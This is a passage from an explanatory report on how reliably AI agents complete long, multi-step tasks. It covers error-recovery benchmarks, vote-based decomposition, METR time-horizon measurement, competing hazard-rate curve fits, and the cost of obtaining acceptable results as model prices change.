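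Measured repair rates are much lower than 90%, though the measurements come from difficult cases. *ReflectPO* (2026) examined Qwen3-8B, a small model, on two tests that required using software tools over several turns. The model made at least one error in 79% of runs on one test and 96% on the other. It later repaired 18.7% of its wrong steps and fully corrected 14.2% of the runs that contained errors. In the formula, a repair rate of 18.7% would lengthen the horizon by only about 23%.

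*CUA-Recovery* (2026) tested six agents, which are models acting through a scaffold, that operate a desktop computer. Each agent started partway through a job that had already gone wrong because of a real agent's mistake. The test contains 2,250 such situations, according to Wang and colleagues. No agent recognised the error more than 44.0% of the time. The best success rate was 25.5%, even when agents had three attempts and needed only one to succeed.

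In *SecondChance* (November 2026), Dokme, Avsian and Heck tested in more detail where agents fail to recover from errors. They collected 129 errors agents had made in tasks such as customer service and managing personal apps, restored the situation immediately after each error, and had 12 models continue from there. Each model tried under four conditions: with no help, with a notice that something had gone wrong, with the location of the error, and with guidance on how to repair it. The best model fully recovered in 16% of cases without help and in 27% with repair guidance.

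Models often failed to fix an error even when told that it existed or where it was. On one set of tasks, this information made little difference, while guidance on how to repair the error raised the number of corrected errors from 10 to 70 in 228 runs. Only 37 of those runs counted as full recoveries. The open-weight models made 57 of the 70 corrections and later undid 10 of them.

The models also differed in what they did after correcting an error. Dokme and colleagues had confirmed that 18 of the customer-service errors could be repaired. With guidance, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol fully recovered from 13 of them. Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model from Meta, corrected 10 but didn't fully recover from any. If it had completed the job properly after each correction, the two models' results would have been fairly similar.

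These percentages can't be used directly as repair rates in the formula. A run counted as a full recovery only if the model finished the whole task and, in customer service, also told the user about the mistake and followed company policy. The researchers proved that 15 of the 129 errors were impossible to fix and could not establish whether 57 others were fixable. They also chose errors that still left something to repair. Many of these were silent, as when an agent turned on roaming for the wrong phone line and the system reported success, which makes them much harder to notice than an ordinary programming error that produces an error message.

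A run can also finish its task without repairing an earlier error. In the tests with personal apps, 40 of 84 successful runs left the original error in place, including some where a duplicate payment remained. An evaluator who checks only whether the requested work is complete would give these runs full marks.

A scaffold can make repair easier by saving the state of a job at intervals. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) stores the model's context together with the state of its working environment, so that the agent can return to a point before the mistake and try again with information from the failed attempt. The paper reports higher success rates with several models and scaffolds. This approach avoids undoing the damage by hand, but it only works where the scaffold controls the environment, so it can restore a folder of files but can't unsend an email to a customer.

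### Splitting a job into tiny steps and voting on each

Another way to complete longer jobs is to leave the model unchanged and correct its errors from outside. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 moves, or 1,048,575.

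The MAKER system makes separate requests to a model for every move. Each request contains the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. The system repeats the request until one answer is three votes ahead of every other. It discards answers that are badly formatted or unusually long, because these are more often wrong. MAKER solved the entire puzzle without a mistake using GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model.

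The calculation behind this is fairly simple. If an answer is correct with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the correct answer reaches a lead of k votes first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Without voting, a model that gets 99.9% of moves right would make about 1,000 errors over the puzzle. With a three-vote lead, the chance of a wrong decision on any move is about one in a billion, so the system completes the puzzle 99.9% of the time. If the model gets only 99% of moves right, the chance of a perfect solution is about 34% with a three-vote lead and about 99% with a four-vote lead. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, but even a three-vote lead takes more than three million requests for this puzzle.

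Voting helps only if the correct answer is the most common one and different attempts don't tend to make the same mistake. Both conditions held here. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 random positions, it never got the same position wrong both times. Even so, one move in the full puzzle needed 18 rounds of voting.

The puzzle also had advantages that ordinary work lacks. The researchers supplied the strategy and knew each step in advance. The model needed only a short description of the position, so it never had to see its earlier mistakes. Each move had one right answer in a fixed format, which made votes easy to count.

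In the billing job, nobody knows at the start how many steps there will be, and finding the right ones is much of the work. Two good corrections to the software will rarely match word for word, so a program can't choose between attempts by counting identical answers. If most attempts make the same wrong diagnosis, voting will select it. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested how reliably a system carries out a plan, not whether it can come up with one. An early version that also divides the problem into steps gave promising results on multiplying large numbers, but that task is far from ordinary work.

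Voting helped much less in the running-sum task, where Sinha and colleagues found that it improved Gemma3-12B only slightly. All the votes on a given turn came from a model reading the same history, including its mistakes, which may be why the votes didn't correct each other as well.

*The Horizon Gap* describes scaffolds that use a looser form of decomposition. They divide a job into smaller goals and give each its own limited context, so a mistake in one part is less likely to affect unrelated decisions. The job has to be divided sensibly, but this approach doesn't require exact answers or a fixed list of moves.

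### How current models decline over more stages

The strongest 2026 models still do worse as jobs get longer, and the scaffold affects how quickly their performance falls. *ExeWorldBench* (Peng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) had models write programs that build chain-reaction machines in the 3D software Blender. For example, a ball might roll down a ramp, knock over dominoes and tip a seesaw. In one task, models had to recreate machines of 4 to 13 stages from images. In another, they had to design a machine that used every component on a list of 4 to 12. Claude Opus 5.5 graded the stages and the connections between them on a scale from 0 to 10.

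The researchers tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both in a single reply and inside their developers' coding scaffolds, Codex CLI and Claude Code, which let a model run and revise its program. When technical errors stopped a single-reply program from running, the researchers had Astra try to fix them without changing the design.

| Task and model | Single reply | Single reply, after attempted repair | In coding scaffold |
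|---|---|---|---|
| From images: GPT-6 Astra | 2.23 | 2.47 | 5.25 |
| From images: Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.83 | 1.84 | 4.08 |
| From components: GPT-6 Astra | 1.83 | 3.34 | 6.11 |
| From components: Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.73 | 2.75 | 5.70 |

The scaffolds roughly doubled or tripled the scores. Fixing crashes explains little of Fable's gain. On the image task, 91% of its single-reply programs ran, and those that ran scored only 2.01 on average, compared with 4.08 in the scaffold. More likely, the scaffold lets the model find and fix machines that run but don't work, such as one whose ball misses the dominoes. The researchers didn't test this directly.

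The scaffold also changed how scores fell as the machines got longer. On the image task, Fable's score dropped sharply at around five stages when it had a single reply. In Claude Code it fell more gradually, though by 13 stages it was down to roughly a fifth of its score on short machines. Astra declined about as much with a single reply, and its score in Codex CLI fell least of all. On the component task, Astra's single-reply score fell below 1 by eight stages, and the decline was again smallest in Codex CLI.

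A fall to a fifth is more than constant accuracy per stage can explain. Even if one failed stage stopped the machine and every later stage scored zero, going from 4 stages to 13 could reduce the average score per stage only to 4/13 of its original value, or about 31%. Fable's programs in Claude Code all ran, so crashes can't account for the rest. The individual stages also appear to have come out worse in longer machines, perhaps because the model had more parts to position and connect. The estimate is rough because there were only a few machines of each length.

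The comparison between scaffolds is more reliable than the comparison between Astra and Fable. Astra helped create and select the tasks, and in Codex CLI it also assembled the reference machines for the image task, which may have favoured it. Such an advantage can't explain why Fable improved so much in Claude Code.

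## How success falls as tasks get longer

Researchers could count the steps or stages in the running sum, the Towers of Hanoi and the chain-reaction machines. Ordinary work rarely has such countable steps, so METR measures a task's length in human time, the time a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

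### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, after working out the rules from examples, takes about an hour. Making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast takes eight hours.

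Skilled people first attempt the tasks while being timed. The researchers used more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The participants had about five years of relevant experience on average, and on most of the longer tasks they earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. One very slow attempt affects this mean less than it would affect an ordinary average. The researchers had no usable timings for 21 tasks, so they relied on estimates.

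Each model then attempts each task about eight times in a scaffold that lets it run commands and code. A program scores every attempt. If a task allows partial scores, the researchers set a threshold based on human performance and count anything below it as a failure.

The last stage is to fit a curve to each model's successes and failures. If t is the human time of a task, the curve is

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

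On a graph with time on a logarithmic scale, this is the S-shaped logistic curve, so statisticians call it log-logistic. Fitting chooses the values of h and β that best match the results. At t = h the success rate is one half, so h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls on either side of it. The same curve passes through 80% at t = h / 4^(1/β), which is the 80% horizon. Because this horizon is calculated from h and β, an error in either will also make it wrong. For the models in the 2025 paper, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

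In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and called the new version Time Horizon 1.1. It has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, although METR had human timings for only five of the 31. Small decisions in the fitting also affect the results. In March, METR (2026) reported correcting a modelling mistake that had made recent models' 50% horizons too long by up to about 20%.

### Why human time is not a count of steps

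A five-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model runs. A note by one of the paper's main authors (METR, 2026) corrects the misreading that a model with this horizon can work alone for five hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a periodically updated results page, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, taking fewer actions and writing code more quickly.

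The time a person needs for a task also depends on both its length and its difficulty. One task may take four hours because it has many simple parts, and another because it contains a single problem that takes most of an afternoon to understand. METR would treat 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, rather than as one long task, because 1,000 people could share them out. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each correction reveals another fault. Such tasks tend to have more steps than short ones, and harder steps, so a lower success rate could come from the number of steps or from their difficulty.

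A task's measured length also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues timed outside contractors and the people who maintained the code on a few real issues from one of METR's own software projects. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One repair took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. The models' success rates were much more consistent with the contractors' times than with the maintainers'. One of the easiest jobs, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes, but the models failed in all of their roughly 30 attempts. METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new employee or a freelancer, not for someone who already knows the project.

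The researchers watched recordings of tasks that took people 5 to 15 minutes and found that people often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of that time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A model reads almost instantly, so human completion time is a weaker guide to how hard these short tasks are for it.

### Three curves that fit much the same results

Philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve than METR's. Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, showed that a constant hazard rate explained the results about as well. An agent with a constant hazard rate has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time, provided it hasn't failed already. Its success rate is

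success rate = 0.5^(t/h)

This is the compounding formula p^n with minutes in place of steps. The 50% horizon is a half-life, like that of a radioactive element.

If the hazard rate is constant, the 80% horizon should also be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had measured horizons of 15 minutes and 59 minutes. That ratio is about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. Agents were already getting better at this. Kwa and colleagues read samples of failed runs and found that GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31, while o1, a later OpenAI model, had done so in only 2 of 32.

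Ord's curve fit people less well. Their success rate fell to 50% at about an hour and a half. With a constant hazard rate, it should have been around 6% on 12-hour tasks, but it was still above 20%.

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. The Weibull curve adds a shape parameter, k:

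success rate = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

The hazard rate is constant if k is 1, falls over time if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1, as it does for a machine that wears out. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models.

Ord changed his mind within two weeks. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February, he explained that he was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The improved fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter will always fit better. He also noted that k had stayed near 0.6 as models improved over the years. Newer models had longer horizons because their risk of failure was lower throughout a task, while the shape of the curve had hardly changed.

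If a model has a 50% horizon of five hours and a constant hazard rate, it has a 13% chance of failing in each hour of human time. With a Weibull shape of 0.6 and the same horizon, the chance is 23% in the first hour but only 8% in the fifth, if the model gets that far.

The comparison with people is less certain than it looks. The participants' 50% horizon was only about an hour and a half, even though METR paid them for up to eight hours per task, and Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially low. The payment scheme encouraged people to guess quickly, or to give up early and move on to a task they expected to earn more from. Since people can give up on a task of any length, such guessing and quitting probably made success depend less on length, which would lower the estimate of k.

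### The 99% horizon depends on the chosen curve

The table compares the three curves for a model with a 50% horizon of five hours. The log-logistic curve, with a slope of 0.8, and the Weibull curve, with a shape of 0.6, are almost equally steep at five hours.

| | Constant hazard | Log-logistic, slope 0.8 | Weibull, shape 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 20-hour task | 6% | 25% | 20% |
| 50% horizon | 5 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours |
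| 80% horizon | 97 minutes | 53 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 90% horizon | 46 minutes | 19 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 4 minutes | 58 seconds | 16 seconds |

The two curves' 80% horizons differ by about a factor of two, and their 99% horizons by a factor of 17. An agent whose hazard rate falls over time, as in the Weibull curve, succeeds more often than constant risk would predict on tasks longer than its 50% horizon, and less often on shorter ones. A falling hazard rate is therefore a disadvantage for someone who needs 99% reliability, because more of the risk comes at the start of a task, so even short tasks are exposed to it.

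METR's results are little help in choosing between the last two columns. According to Ord, Hamilton found that the log-logistic curve fitted slightly better, but Ord still slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data. In one of his examples, the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic curve's. With the round numbers in the table it is about a quarter, so the size of the gap depends on the details of the fit.

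Better data on short tasks could in principle settle the matter. On one-minute tasks, the constant-hazard curve in the table gives a success rate of 99.8%, the log-logistic curve 99.0% and the Weibull curve 97.8%. But if a model attempted 100 such tasks once each, it would fail an average of 0.2, 1 or 2 of them, depending on the curve. One or two tasks with faulty instructions or a faulty scoring program would produce a difference as large as those between the curves. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues say that measuring horizons at 95% or more would take a very large set of tasks with almost no errors, and METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon.

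METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% and 80% horizons, which have followed very similar trends. Even if they do, nobody knows how long those horizons are now. If a model's 50% horizon is five hours, raising its 99% horizon to five hours would take about six doublings with a constant hazard rate, eight with the log-logistic curve and ten with the Weibull curve.

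### Why a flattening curve does not show that risk falls

Hamilton and Ord took the shape of the curve as evidence that an agent that gets through the first hour of a task is less likely to fail in the second. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that the curve can't support this conclusion, however precisely METR measures it. Each point on the curve comes from a different group of tasks, and nobody observed the same task at both one hour and two.

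Tasks that take a human the same time can differ in how hard they are for a model. Suppose a model meets two equally common kinds of task, with a half-life of 20 hours on the easy kind and one hour on the hard kind. Its hazard rate is constant within any one task. Its average success rate is 73% on one-hour tasks, 47% on four-hour tasks and 44% on five-hour tasks. On tasks of four hours or more, the model fails almost all of the hard ones, so nearly all its successes are on easy ones. Someone who read these figures as the history of a single task would wrongly conclude that the model's chance of failing falls from 27% in the first hour to 7% in the fifth.

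Demographers have known about this effect for decades. Ord mentioned it in 2025, when he suggested that a mixture of people with different abilities might explain why human success fell so slowly. Zhao works out its extent in a model where each task multiplies a common hazard by its own level of difficulty. In this model, a log-logistic curve with slope β can come from tasks with any within-task shape k of at least β. The same curve with a slope of 0.8 could therefore come from tasks whose risk falls (k = 0.8), stays constant (k = 1) or rises steeply (k = 2). The same applies to a Weibull curve, so an estimate of 0.6 shows only that k is at least 0.6. When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard rate and widely varying difficulty, a Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53, lower than Hamilton's estimates for leading models.

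METR's results confirm that tasks of equal length differ a lot. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Its results varied from run to run only on the remaining third. So a 50% success rate at a given length doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on each task. A user whose jobs resemble the tasks GPT-5 always completed might find it reliable, while another user with equally long jobs might never get an acceptable result.

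### What repeated runs add

Running the same task more than once provides some of the information the curve lacks. If a model has exactly a 50% chance on every task of some length, two runs of the same task will both succeed 25% of the time. If it always succeeds on half of the tasks and never on the rest, both runs will succeed 50% of the time. GPT-5 falls in between. Its results vary between runs on a third of the tasks, and if it succeeds half the time on those, both runs would succeed about 42% of the time across all the tasks.

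Zhao uses this agreement between runs to estimate how risk changes within a task. If the hazard rate is constant, two attempts at a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one attempt at an equally difficult two-hour task. If the rate rises during a task, the second hour is riskier than the first, so the single task that matches the two attempts is shorter than two hours. If the rate falls, the matching task is longer than two hours.

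Let Z be a task's difficulty, t the time it takes a human, and s the time scale. One run succeeds with probability exp(−Z(t/s)^k). The probability that two independent runs both succeed is the square of this, which doubles the exponent. Making the task 2^(1/k) times as long would also double it. An evaluator can therefore plot the rates of single and double success against human time and measure the horizontal distance between the curves as a ratio of times. A ratio of 2 means constant risk (k = 1). The ratio would be 3.2 with k = 0.6 and 1.4 with k = 2.

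Zhao applied this to the individual runs METR has published for both versions of its task set. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that, in these runs, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases. About 60% would be expected if runs were independent and success depended only on the model and how long the task takes a human.

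Zhao found no model whose 95% confidence interval lay entirely on the side of falling risk, though this doesn't show that falling risk never occurs. For the five strongest models on the older task set (o4-mini, o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max), the intervals lay entirely on the side of rising risk. These models succeeded in both of two runs of a task about as often as in one run of a task 1.2 to 1.35 times as long, which corresponds to values of k between about 2.3 and 4.1.

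The results on the newer task set are less clear. With every pair of runs included, nine of the ten strongest models again had intervals on the side of rising risk. But when Zhao kept only tasks that people had timed, none did. So the result may depend at least partly on how METR estimated human times for the other tasks.

All of these estimates rest on assumptions that METR's data can't confirm. One is that runs of the same task are independent once its difficulty is taken into account. If a server fault made several runs fail together, their results would match for a reason unrelated to the task, and risk would seem to rise more than it does. Zhao's main results for the five models therefore compare runs that METR started in separate batches, which removes the effect of faults confined to one batch but not of faults that affect several. The estimates also assume that the spread of difficulty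 is the same for short and long tasks, that the overall curve is log-logistic, and that METR didn't choose which tasks to run again based on how the earlier runs turned out.

To draw conclusions about what happens during a task, we must also assume that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one. This is hard to believe of METR's set, in which the three-second question about the shell script has little in common with the first three seconds of speeding up a trading tool. Without this assumption, a k above 1 means only that the chance of failure on a task grows faster than the time a human needs for it. A model that either has or lacks the knowledge for each task would produce the same pattern. In the extreme case, where the model either always succeeds or always fails at each task, the estimate of k would be infinite regardless of what happened during the tasks.

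Zhao's paper is a recent single-author preprint. Zhao states that AI assistants did much of the derivation and wrote the code, and that he checked the proofs and results himself. The argument against inferring from the curve that risk falls doesn't depend on the code, and the example with two kinds of task is enough to establish it. The estimates from repeated runs deserve more caution.

Running the same task repeatedly at each of several lengths, for example by stopping it at fixed points, would give better evidence. The running-sum experiment of Sinha and colleagues comes close to this, and it found that the risk of failure rose as the job went on. Nobody has yet shown how far this applies to METR's tasks, where later work may be easier than earlier work and an agent can often go back and correct earlier mistakes.

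### When the 50% and 80% horizons grow at different rates

If a release multiplies both horizons by the same number, the curve keeps its shape and moves towards longer tasks. That was the usual pattern up to 2025, when Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204. Individual models can depart from it considerably, as METR's figures for three Claude models show:

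| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (older task set) | 59 min | 15 min | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (older task set) | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | at least 5.2 |

Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold but the 80% horizon didn't even double. Working back from each pair of horizons to METR's log-logistic curve gives the success rates that the two models would have on tasks of different lengths:

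| Human time | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 92% | 91% |
| 15 minutes | 80% | 85% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 71% |
| 4 hours | 19% | 53% |

On these figures, a user with five-minute tasks would have noticed no difference, while one with four-hour tasks would have seen the success rate nearly triple. The slight drop at five minutes comes from fitting a single smooth curve to both short and long tasks, and is not evidence that the newer model was worse.

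People who can easily recognise a bad result and try again can start giving the newer model four-hour tasks, even though it fails nearly half of them. Those who need it to succeed four times out of five can only give it tasks of up to 27 minutes, not much longer than before.

Claude Opus 4.5 puzzled Ord. Its 50% horizon was excellent but its 80% horizon was ordinary, which should mean a flatter curve and a k closer to the human value. Yet Hamilton's estimate of its k was similar to other models'. Ord suspected noise, and the uncertainty was large. On the older task set, which had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, METR gave a range of 110 to 1,268 minutes for the 50% horizon. Zhao used a somewhat different procedure on the same set and got a 50% horizon of 132 minutes, compared with METR's 289. The slope of Zhao's curve implies an 80% horizon of about 33 minutes, close to METR's 27. The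 choice of procedure therefore changes the 50% figure by more than a factor of two but hardly affects the 80% figure, and much of the unusual gap between the two horizons may come from having so few long tasks.

From Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Mythos Preview, the reported 80% horizon grew almost sevenfold. The 50% horizon grew by a factor of at least 3.3, but the true increase could be much larger because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon would have to be about 33 hours for the two horizons to have grown by the same factor. The task set also changed between the two measurements, which makes the comparison less certain.

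If the 80% horizon did grow faster, people who hand over jobs of moderate length would have gained more than the 50% figure suggests. On METR's older figures, Claude Opus 4.5 would fail about 44% of tasks that take a person three hours, and Claude Mythos Preview would fail about 20%. Someone who has to check every result and redo the failures by hand would have less than half as much work to redo, even on tasks far shorter than those either model completes only half the time.

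## What small differences amount to when a model does many jobs

The same improvement in a model saves ten times as much rework for someone who hands over 200 three-hour tasks a year as for someone who hands over 20. The saving grows in proportion to the number of tasks, whereas errors inside a single long job compound.

### When failures add up and when they compound

For the retailer that sorts 100,000 customer emails a month, raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% cuts the number of misrouted emails from about 1,000 to about 500. If each mistake costs $2 in staff time, the better model saves $1,000 a month, or one cent per email, so the retailer should be willing to pay up to that much more for it.

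The small difference compounds again if the whole batch has to be right. If a bank rejects a payroll file over one wrong entry, a file of 100 entries has the same chance of success as a job of 100 dependent steps, which is 37% with the older model and 61% with the newer one. But the payroll file is easier to fix. Because the entries don't depend on each other, a clerk who finds the wrong one can correct it and leave the other 99 alone.

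Mistakes in separate jobs can still share a cause. If the retailer redesigns its returns form and the model misreads the new version, it may mishandle hundreds of emails in the same week. For a given total, clustered mistakes are often less trouble than scattered ones, because staff notice them sooner and one change to the instructions may fix them all. Clustering also leaves more batches entirely correct.

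### The cost of an acceptable result

The price of an attempt is only part of what a finished job costs. Let c be that price, v the cost of checking the result, p the success rate and r the cost of repairing a failed result by hand. If a person makes one attempt, checks it and repairs whatever fails, the average cost of an acceptable result is

c + v + (1 − p) × r

Software repairs like the billing job can serve as an example, with invented prices. An engineer's time costs $80 an hour, checking a repair takes 15 minutes, and doing the repair by hand takes two hours.

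| | Cheaper model | Dearer model |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 70% | 85% |
| Price per attempt | $1 | $5 |
| Checking | $20 | $20 |
| Average cost of repair by hand | $48 | $24 |
| Average cost of an acceptable result | $69 | $49 |

The more expensive model costs five times as much per attempt, but each working repair costs $20 less. When checking costs are equal, a more expensive model saves money overall whenever its extra price is less than its gain in success rate multiplied by the cost of a repair. Here that product is 15% of $160, or $24. The retailer's limit of one cent per email comes from the same rule.

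The formula leaves out failures that the engineer misses. If the engineer misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure later costs the company $1,000, the more expensive model's advantage grows from $20 to about $33.

Another option is to discard a failed result and try again. If attempts are independent, a success takes 1/p attempts on average, so the average cost is (c + v)/p. That comes to $30.00 for the cheaper model and $29.41 for the more expensive one, which is almost the same. Without any checking cost, the cheaper model would cost much less per success, at $1.43 against $5.88. Checking costs almost nothing for software with thorough automatic tests. Where a person has to check the work, every failed attempt also wastes a check, which favours the more reliable model.

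The same trade-off applies to settings within one model. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) varied a coding agent's thinking effort and the wording of the user's request on five software tasks. On one task, a fault in the astronomy library Astropy, the agent working from the original report succeeded 47% of the time at low effort and 99% at high effort. At low effort it would need about 2.1 attempts per success, so high effort costs less per success if each attempt costs less than about 2.1 times as much. That threshold is somewhat higher if someone has to check each attempt. When the request was reworded in ten versions with more structure, the agent succeeded 99.6% of the time across them. On the other four tasks, it succeeded always or almost always at every setting, so extra thinking could add almost nothing.

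### Is completed work getting cheaper?

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied archived token prices by the number of tokens models used on three tests: difficult science questions, competition mathematics and software repairs. From April 2024 to November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about five to ten a year. This estimate covers only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. Among all models, the price fell more slowly, by almost a factor of two. The result for software repairs, the test closest to ordinary work, is based on only 19 models and is much less certain.

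How fast prices fell also depended heavily on the score required. On the science questions, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell by a factor of only 1.7.

Over the same period, the cost of running the leading models on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because those models were larger and wrote out more reasoning. Someone who always switches to the best model may therefore pay more per task each year, while someone who needs only a fixed level of performance pays much less. On the science questions, Gundlach and colleagues associate roughly half of the measured progress with higher spending, since scores improved about half as fast when they held the cost of running the test constant.

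Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, studied the market more broadly, including models that aren't the cheapest option for anyone. After adjusting for capability, Zhu estimates that list prices per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 59%. The prices of models already on sale hardly moved. Nearly all of the decline came from new releases that offered more capability at similar prices. Half of the decline came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini entered Zhu's price index. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026.

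Prices per token leave out how many tokens a job takes. For the price per completed task, three versions of Zhu's index showed a rise of about 36% a year, a rise of about 120% and a fall of about 38%. Every interval included zero, so the data can't show whether this price is rising or falling. The main reason is that the token counts come from one set of measurements in July or August 2026, which Zhu had to apply to earlier months as well. The paper's November 2026 revision withdraws the per-task result reported in the first version.

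Zhu cites a far stronger conclusion from a report by Emberson and Roodman at Epoch AI. They estimate that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, if the user always takes the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget. Epoch AI used the same figure to present AI as getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology. Zhu can't test the estimate, because the data include only 14 of the 87 models that were ever the cheapest option. The two estimates also measure different things. A company that reviews its choice of model every month might see something like the larger fall, but one that stays with the same model will see very little of it.

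Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5.5 show the difference between the price per token and the cost per job. If token prices are 20% lower than for Opus 5 and running costs are about 40% lower, the tokens used on a typical job must cost about a quarter less even at Opus 5's prices, though the model wouldn't necessarily use a quarter fewer tokens. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, the text the agent wrote at low effort made up 3.6% of its tokens but 54% of the bill, at the list prices of the model Kimi K3. A model that writes more concisely can therefore save a good deal of money while its total token count barely changes.

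Even a 40% price cut may matter little to someone who checks the results. In the repair example, it would lower the more expensive model's price from $5 to $3 and the cost of an acceptable result from $49 to $47. Raising the success rate from 85% to 90% would save $8. The retailer sorting emails, who checks almost nothing, would care much more about the price.

### Why a second attempt often fails too

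The calculation for retries assumed that the model is just as likely to succeed after a failed attempt. In practice, a failure is often a sign that the model can't do the task.

Two measures depend on this. Repeat success, written pass^k, is the probability that k separate runs of the same task all succeed, which matters to a company that runs the same job every night. The second measure is the probability that at least one run succeeds, which someone who plans to retry needs to know. The table shows both for three imaginary models, each with a 50% success rate.

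| How success varies between tasks | At least one of four runs succeeds | All four runs succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on every task | 94% | 6% |
| Always on a third, never on a third, 50% on the rest | 65% | 35% |
| Always on half, never on half | 50% | 50% |

The middle row resembles GPT-5's results on METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. Four runs are far more likely to end the same way than in the first row, so repeat success is much higher and retries help much less.

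METR's data as a whole show the same pattern. Runs of the same task all agreed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% that Nguyen and Fithian would expect if the runs were independent. Some of the excess must come from tasks that are unusually easy or hard for their length. Retries are still no more useful, because an engineer facing a failed attempt usually doesn't know which kind of task it is. Nguyen and Fithian also allow for a model being better or worse at a task than its general ability would suggest. For both reasons, a fifth run of the same model on the same task adds less information than the first.

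Retries can save much less money when failures aren't independent. Suppose the engineer in the repair example lets the cheaper model try up to three times before taking over. If attempts were independent, the average cost of an acceptable result would fall from $69 to about $34. Now suppose the model always succeeds on 60% of repairs, never on 20%, and half the time on the other 20%. Its success rate is still 70%, but the average cost with up to three attempts is about $69, the same as with one. Checking two more failed attempts at each repair the model can never do costs almost as much as retries save on the others. The more expensive model, at $49 with a single attempt, is then the better choice.

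Changing something between attempts may work better than repeating the same attempt. The success rate on the Astropy task rose from 47% to nearly 100% with a clearer request or more thinking. With two attempts at 47%, at least one would succeed only about 72% of the time, even if they were independent. Switching to another model could also help if the first has a particular weakness, but it would help less if the task is hard for every model.

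Agreement between runs helps people who need the same job to work every time. In the preprint *The Reliability Gap*, Merlet Echavarría (2026) used METR's data to find the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding in four out of four runs. Zhao reports that, averaged over models, this horizon is 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon on METR's older task set and 2.39 times shorter on the newer one. A model with an ordinary horizon of five hours would have a four-run horizon of a little over two hours.

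Merlet Echavarría correctly treats this difference as a gap in reliability, but independent runs would make it much wider. For four independent runs to have a 50% chance of all succeeding, each needs an 84% chance. On METR's type of curve, with the slope of 0.8 used earlier, a model with a five-hour horizon has an 84% chance of success on tasks that take about 37 minutes.

### Accuracy has risen faster than consistency

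Whether newer models are becoming more dependable is a separate question from how often they succeed. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) argue in *Beyond pass@1* that most tests measure success on a single attempt, while companies need consistent success over repeated attempts, and that the two diverge.

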